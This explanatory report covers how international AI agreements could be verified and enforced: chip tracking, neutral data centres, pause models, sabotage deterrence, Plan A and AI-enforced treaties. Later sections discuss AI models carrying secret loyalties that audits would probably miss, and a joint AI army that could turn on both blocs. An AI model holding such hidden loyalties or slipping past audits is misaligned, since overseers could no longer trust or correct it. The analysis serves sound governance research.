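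*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the uses a country declares follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The second task is harder, and a registry that followed advanced chips from the factory to the data centre would help with it. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would leave ordinary users alone.

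Inside a data centre, inspectors could compare the declared work with power readings or with the data passing between chips. Security features built into the chips could keep their own records. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could provide evidence that doesn't depend on any of this equipment. Baker and colleagues count six such layers of verification, largely independent of one another. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation in time, together they would have a 78% chance.

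Inspectors could also examine the record of a training run, which includes the data, the settings and successive versions of the model. With enough computing power they could repeat parts of the run and see whether they got the same result. But such a record contains nearly everything a rival would need to copy the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to check it without handing it over:

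1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, which identify the data and programs without revealing them.
2. The country under inspection later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The codes confirm that this is the same data.
4. The other side's tests run on the data inside the neutral centre, and only the results leave it.

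Neither government sees the other's secrets. The tests also stay secret, partly because a government that knew them in advance could prepare for them. In theory, this arrangement removes the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control, but both governments would have to trust the hardware and the building.

### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest head start

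Hardware might also enforce rules. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips fitted with a tamper-resistant second processor. In an agreement based on verification, this processor would only report what the chip has done. If the agreement instead relied on built-in rules, the processor would block forbidden work, and a country could change the rules only if all or most of the other parties signed the update.

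Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable than one based on rules built into the chips, even though built-in rules seem safer because no government could suddenly withdraw from them. If one side breaks a verification-based agreement, the other can respond at once with all its chips. Under built-in rules, a state that freed its own chips from the limits would have a larger head start, because its rival's chips would still be restricted and might take a long time to free.

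Aarne and Petrie model how large a head start an agreement can survive. They value continued cooperation at 1, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. The expected value of breaking the agreement is the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by the first defector's chance of winning if there is none. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cooperation is stable as long as the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep this chance much closer to 50%.

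The result is less reassuring for lock-in, because the limit falls to 56% if winning is worth 2. If the winner could also control its AI perfectly, eliminating the shared risk, the limit would be 50%, and a government would lose nothing by defecting even without a head start.

Agreements based on verification leave every chip unrestricted, so the collapse of one could set off a very fast race. They would also be dangerous if a party could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, because any response would come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not think such a quick advantage is plausible at present.

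### Readiness and cost

Harack and colleagues estimate what governments could verify today and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on AI work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and answering AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

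These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that a developer could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. New monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign extremely complex hardware and then replace the old chips.

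Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They could think of a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but it isn't clear how well they would work against a government that had chosen its staff for loyalty.

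There has been some progress since. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a security technology already present in some leading AI chips. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. A system that could do that would need a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking, much longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning.

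Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost of verification. Harack and colleagues list the cost of installing network devices on a large scale as an open question. Some checks can be cheap because they rely on samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished security devices. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, rising to 95% if it had compromised 3,000. They also consider having rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same chip, so that neither has to trust the other's. They think an agreement could survive even if this raised the extra cost from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

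### Why a pause gets harder to police

Inspections might not be enough for a long agreement, even if they worked equally well every year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. A country that secretly restarts its research later in the pause can advance faster because by then it has more compute.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months. After 24 months, the gap between the two countries' AI is unchanged, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months instead of 12.

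The leader's response window therefore shrinks. Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1 and S is 0.6. By the formula above, inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. They make discoveries at random times, so a shorter window requires more frequent discoveries, which cost more.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time inspectors can take to find a breakout (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for inspections |
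|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Inspections need to catch only about one breakout in three, so the average time to a discovery can be longer than the window. Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1. An agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than cooperation is worth, so both countries would rather race.

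Changing one assumption at a time moves this date a long way.

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | Month 10.9 |
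| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never begins |

In Gan's model, matched safety research lowers the risk of a disaster under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The model stops at month 31.8 because after that the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

In the last row of the table, which matters for real rivals, a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too quickly for the inspections that the two countries could afford. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement between them could at least start. Evenly matched rivals might find it easier to accept equal terms, but they would have less time to react to cheating.

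These dates are not forecasts. Gan takes the speed and danger of AI development from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and says no evidence guides the values that the model puts on survival and control. The game also assumes milder risks than the scenario. Under the scenario's risks, which give a race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, though in the same scenario a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first.

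The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because the time to respond will shrink in any pause that lets compute keep growing. An agreement could slow this by limiting compute as well as research. Aarne and Petrie think governments could verify a cap on the total compute in data centres by tracking the supply of chips, without special hardware.

Gan's payoffs also depend on a disaster that both countries fear. If perfect control of AI removed that risk, each country's gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and inspectors would need a 70% chance of catching a breakout. At Gan's inspection costs, no agreement could begin. But Gan's model includes no value for an open future in itself. If each country valued it at 1, a fifth of what it would get from surviving with full control, the required chance would fall to 20% and cooperation could again last until month 31.8.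 How much governments care about keeping the future open may therefore matter as much as the quality of inspections.

### When civilian and military AI look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments will accept inspections of AI at all. In their essay for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart, but AI is spread so widely through the economy and the armed forces that doing so would reveal too much. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, whereas one who examined a general-purpose AI model, its data and its uses might learn about both the country's weapons and its leading companies.

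Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware and leave records of their reasoning that auditors can follow. They point out that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stood above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

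Their objection is weaker against a limit on all large training runs. If the same limit applies to everyone, inspectors don't need to know whether a run is civilian or military, and they could use a neutral data centre to check that it kept to the limit without learning much else. The objection is stronger against rules about how governments use AI. Harack and colleagues largely accept it for weapons, since almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

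Vaynman and Volpe expect the members of a cartel to follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else. They also acknowledge that some forms of AI governance could entrench the leading companies.

### Checking whom the machines obey

A country could respect every limit on training and still use permitted AI to entrench its rulers. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that human-level systems would be enough for this, even a perfectly verified ban on superintelligence would not prevent it. Baker and colleagues recognise a general form of this problem. Inspectors might confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, but someone still has to show that the limit achieves its purpose.

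To verify that nobody is entrenching themselves, inspectors would need answers to different questions.

| Question | Possible evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did a training run use? | Chip counts, power readings and training records | Good, after a few years' work |
| Which AI model do the police use? | Hardware that identifies the model it is running | Fairly good in data centres, poor in weapons and other mobile devices |
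| Who can give it orders or change its instructions? | Access records, written instructions and the law | Little studied |
| Does it secretly serve someone else? | Training records and tests of its behaviour | No reliable method yet |

The third question may be the most important for a country's own citizens. Aarne and Petrie observe in a footnote that if an army consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls them controls the country. They suggest that hardware guarantees could help keep the army under democratic, civilian control, but consider this outside the scope of their work.

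Harack and colleagues discuss several ways to check military AI. Inspectors might confirm that the AI in a weapon has no access to the trigger, or review its sealed records after a conflict. They might also confirm that the installed model is one they have approved, but this would need hardware that, as far as Harack and colleagues know, nobody has built. These checks mainly test whether a weapon follows the laws of war or leaves decisions to a human, so they wouldn't show whether that human was acting lawfully or had, for example, illegally dissolved parliament.

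Inspections could also come too late. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could protect their secrets by letting inspectors see records only after an agreed delay. That might be acceptable if a breakout took a year, but martial law in Seoul lasted six hours. If that attempt had succeeded, reviewing the records a month later would have been useless. Inspectors would therefore have to establish who could command the machines before anyone deployed them, and then keep confirming that this had not changed.

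Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get this kind of access, because governments guard few things more closely than their military command systems. A country's own courts or legislature could see secrets that its government would never show a rival. They could use some of the same tools, for example to confirm that the police are running the model that auditors examined. But they would have to be independent of the person they were checking, and a would-be ruler would have good reason to replace them first.

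Even an honest inspection might not reveal the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. A complete training record would help, since auditors could search it for material that taught the model to favour somebody. Repeating parts of the training would prove only that the record was genuine. Harack notes that people can inspect every byte of ordinary code and prove that it does its job. But a trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can yet read in this way, so auditors have to rely largely on tests. If a model would act against its institution in only one situation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen situations would have about a 10% chance of including such a situation.

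Verification could also make a ruler stronger. Baker and colleagues warn that, without restraint, it could centralise information and power. A registry of every large data centre would be useful to a government that wanted to stop its opponents from using AI, and chips that followed its rules would be even more useful. Aarne and Petrie think devices that only report are harder to abuse, because the chips' owners know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. Being able to refuse gives owners some protection against a foreign government, but much less against their own.

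## Proposals for enforcing an agreement to keep the future open

Rivals need a reason to sign an agreement to keep the future open, and they may have the best reason while none of them knows who would win a race. Enforcing the agreement is harder. Inspectors can report that a government has broken it, but someone still has to stop that government, and anyone able to stop every attempt at lock-in might also be strong enough to carry one out.

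### Why rivals might sign early

In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The example assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. If each tenfold increase above 1 unit adds 1 point of utility, winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If the two countries agreed to share everything equally, each would have 5,000 units.

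When the odds are uneven, a country with probability *p* of winning values its gamble at 10 to the power 4*p* guaranteed units. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives the least it would accept.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
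| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

Both countries would accept an even split if the United States' chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the leader would want more than half. A deal would still be possible at 99%, but the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything, so the agreement would mostly confirm its dominance.

Waiting lowers the expected gain from a deal even if nobody knows which way the odds will move. If the odds are even today but one side will have a 90% chance next year, the gain falls from 9,800 units to about 6,020, whichever side pulls ahead. Forethought shows that the expected gain shrinks over time from any starting odds. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

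Both governments could be overconfident and still prefer the deal. Even if each were 90% sure of winning, it would value racing at 3,980 units, less than the 5,000 it would get from the deal. But this depends on logarithmic utility. A leader who wanted to spread an ideology as widely as possible might value the last unit as much as the first. Such a leader would gain nothing from the deal at even odds, and would rather race with a 51% chance of winning.

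The same difference affects how much enforcement an agreement needs. Suppose a country with 5,000 units tries to seize everything, and ends up with 10,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. With logarithmic utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92%, so enforcers who would stop one attempt in ten are enough to deter it. The ideological leader would try whenever the chance was above 50%.

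An early deal also commits people before they understand what they are giving away. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. An early deal can also exclude people. In the American and Chinese example, the two countries divide all 10,000 units between themselves and leave none for anyone else, much as Spain and Portugal divided lands at Tordesillas without consulting the people who lived there.

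### Growing in step

Proposals for enforcing an agreement differ in who acts, what they act against and how they would stop a violator.

| Method | Who acts | Against what | How they stop a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Each rival | Growth beyond the agreed rate | Retaliation before the lead is decisive |
| Threatened sabotage | Each rival | Projects to build superintelligence | Covert sabotage, then cyberattacks, then military strikes |
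| A treaty to halt superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Large training runs and some research | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Slow development with exposed data centres | Each rival | Runaway AI research | Destruction of the other side's new data centres |
| A treaty enforced by AI | AI systems that both sides have inspected | Any breach of the terms | Machines that refuse orders or use force |

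Under balanced growth, rivals agree to expand at the same rate and to punish small breaches, which turns one decisive contest into a repeated game. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Suppose the American and Chinese economies start out equal, and AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After one year, the American economy would be only 25% larger, and China could still respond. After ten years, it would be about nine times as large.

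As in other repeated games, enforcement depends on each side noticing a breach and responding in time. Factories and power stations are easy to count, but Forethought worries that one side could build up the crucial technologies in secret.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a harsher form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals could secretly damage the project, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not begin. The paper says this situation may soon exist whether or not anyone plans it, and suggests ways to keep it stable. States would not need an agreement first, since they can already carry out cyberattacks.

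According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to damage it. Security measures that keep thieves out of an AI company may therefore reduce stability by also keeping saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

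It may also be unclear when to attack. An exchange about a later plan, under the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of attempting a breakout each year, and monitors raise the alarm in 90% of years with an attempt and 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would be real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent project, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

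The threat of sabotage protects an open future only while it is mutual. A state that could disable every rival's AI while shielding its own would gain a decisive advantage. Like nuclear deterrence, the threat also does little to stop a government from entrenching itself at home.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's limit is well below what leading developers had already used by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last decades, until researchers knew how to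 build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that they want nearly every country to join. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and restrict research that led towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. Countries that refused to comply would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and members would disrupt their projects if nothing else worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did.

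An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The two countries together could put enormous pressure on almost any other country. But if one of them broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to stop it, and the treaty would then depend on much the same threats as mutual sabotage does.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but say the risk is lower than on the present course. A halt would protect against authoritarian control by keeping better tools for it out of rulers' hands. But two governments would know where nearly all the advanced chips were and would decide which research was allowed. The treaty is also aimed mainly at AI that escapes human control. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines superintelligence as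 AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An obedient system that could keep a government in power but could not destroy humanity would not meet that definition.

### Plan A and the hostage data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a slower route to superintelligence instead of a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In its scenario, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

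Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would prohibit intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself by taking over AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models, and others would be free to catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator. Kokotajlo thinks this would make a monopoly less likely and secret loyalties harder to hide, but admits it might not stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

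As in Gan's model of a pause, growing compute would make any later race faster. Plan A therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China could each easily destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips might need regular codes from the other to keep working. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each could seize the other's buildings without attacking its homeland.

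Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the threat to destroy a violator's data centres may fail. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The victim of a breach would have to notice it, decide what to do and destroy the data centres within that time.

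The victim might also prefer not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first, but here it could protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. In the scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. After mutual destruction, only chips in protected storage would remain, of which China would have 8% and the United States 80%. By attacking, China would therefore greatly harm its own economy and fall further behind.

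Kokotajlo replies that destroying the data centres should also harm the country that does it, because otherwise governments would threaten it in every trade dispute. He expects a country to accept that harm if it believed it was about to lose everything. But another country could still violate the agreement without provoking this response if it kept the risk low enough. Suppose China would lose 40 units of value by destroying the data centres and 100 by falling under permanent American control. The United States could raise the risk of such control to almost 40% before China had reason to respond.

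A milder penalty would help, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. Kokotajlo replies that even this would be better than the current situation, and invites others to design something better. The shutdown codes might provide a milder penalty if a country could withhold them from a few data centres at a time.

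In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that governments would get that far. They would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever judged disputes, and the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

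### Treaties that machines enforce

To solve the problem of the reluctant victim, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. A violator could no longer hope that its rival would hesitate, but nobody could question a false alarm before the AI systems acted on it.

Forethought considers gentler versions, in which AI systems impose small penalties for small breaches. A country could also install a system that would damage its own economy if the country broke the treaty, and let its rival inspect the system. This resembles the foreclosure guarantees and automatic penalties that Patell and Guest examined, and the rival would again need a way to check that the system worked.

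MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, extends his scheme for an AI-enforced constitution to treaties between countries. Every police and military robot in both countries would have the treaty among its goals, and each side would check the other's machines by examining how their AI works internally. If that were possible, the agreement could last indefinitely, because a leader who decided to break it would have no forces that would help. Researchers can't yet read an AI system's goals this way, so for now such a treaty would depend on trusting the designers.

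The two countries could instead build a joint army run by AI and bound to the treaty. In the past, a world police force strong enough to be useful would have given whoever captured it more power than any other political institution could. Forethought hopes that capture would be less of a danger if both countries designed the AI, because they could in principle make its motives easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

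### Who restrains the enforcer?

To see why the size of a joint army matters, suppose two blocs each have forces with a strength of 100, and the stronger side always wins.

| Strength of the joint army | If one bloc breaks the treaty | If one bloc captures the army | If the army turns on both blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The army needs the other bloc's help | That bloc wins, 120 to 100 | The blocs win |
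| 150 | The army can win alone | That bloc wins, 250 to 100 | The blocs win if they unite |
| 250 | The army can win alone | That bloc wins, 350 to 100 | The army wins |

A small army can't rule by itself, but it gives decisive power to whoever captures it. A larger army could act against one bloc without the other's help, and if it grows large enough, neither bloc can resist it. If an AI commands the army, the blocs will compete over the AI's design instead, and one side could gain control of the whole army by giving the AI a secret loyalty.

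Even an incorruptible enforcer might preserve the wrong arrangements, which would be lock-in even though nobody had been conquered. If citizens in one of MacAskill's treaty states elected a government that rejected the treaty, the police and military robots would presumably resist that government. Fixed shares of the world's resources would also bind people who had never agreed to them.

Plan A ends with an enforcer of this kind. Once people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the systems control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. National leaders still decide policy, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to help with a coup. This would be a strong defence against one person seizing power. How the AI defines a coup would be extremely important, though, because an unelected government might use the same protection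 against people trying to replace it with a democracy.

### Keeping an agreement open to change

An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with new talks near its end. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if one side's chance of winning had risen to 99% by the time of the new talks, it would demand at least 91% of what was left to divide. Both sides would foresee this and might race for the stronger position before the agreement ended.

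A rolling term could reduce that danger. If the parties renewed a 20-year agreement every year, a country that refused to renew would still be bound for 19 years, and the others would have that long to prepare. The enforcer would also have to stand down on time. An AI might be more likely to do this than a human ruler if its designers could make it indifferent to keeping power, but they would need to be sure they had succeeded before giving it control of an army.

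Amendment rules let people correct mistakes without waiting for the agreement to expire. Suppose ten countries govern a treaty and each is independently 80% likely to support a necessary change. If all ten must agree, the change has an 11% chance of passing. If seven votes are enough, the chance is 88%, but seven countries could then rewrite the treaty at the expense of the other three. Scher and colleagues would keep the number of decision-makers small so that they can respond quickly, but a small group can also more easily change the rules in its own favour.

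Dividing control can reduce the risk of both rash action and inaction. For example, three countries could share a switch for shutting down a violator's chips. Suppose each independently has a 5% chance of wanting to press it wrongly and a 90% chance of wanting to press it when it should. If any one country can act, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 14%. If all three must agree, they stop only 73% of real violations. Requiring two out of three lowers the chance of a wrongful shutdown to 0.7% and stops 97% of violations.

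These figures assume that the three decide independently, but real governments can conspire. Davidson worries that if Europe caught up, China and Europe might together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that for any plan that spreads power widely, the governments carrying it out could choose a similar version that keeps the power for themselves, and would rationally prefer it. Dividing control among governments therefore protects them from one another more reliably than it protects everybody else, so courts, legislatures and the public would need some of the keys too.

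An agreement could also be much narrower and forbid only irreversible acts, such as giving one person sole command of a robot army or claiming distant resources permanently. Countries could otherwise govern themselves as they liked, and enforcers would need fewer powers. Forethought proposes a similar limit for private deals, under which people could commit only a small part of their future resources, perhaps 10%. If governments accepted such a cap, later generations could decide what to do with the other 90%.

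The parties would still have to agree on what counts as irreversible, and the argument over Plan A shows how hard that is. Kokotajlo prefers to hold back new algorithms and let compute grow, because a government can destroy a data centre but can't undo a discovery. Davidson would start by holding back chips and letting software improve slowly. He argues that governments could always add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on.

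Kokotajlo asks what people could reverse, while Davidson asks what they would reverse. Davidson's test is probably better for lock-in, since a ruler may be free to reform society and never do so. But it is harder to write into a treaty, because inspectors can check whether a switch works but not whether a future government will be willing to use it.
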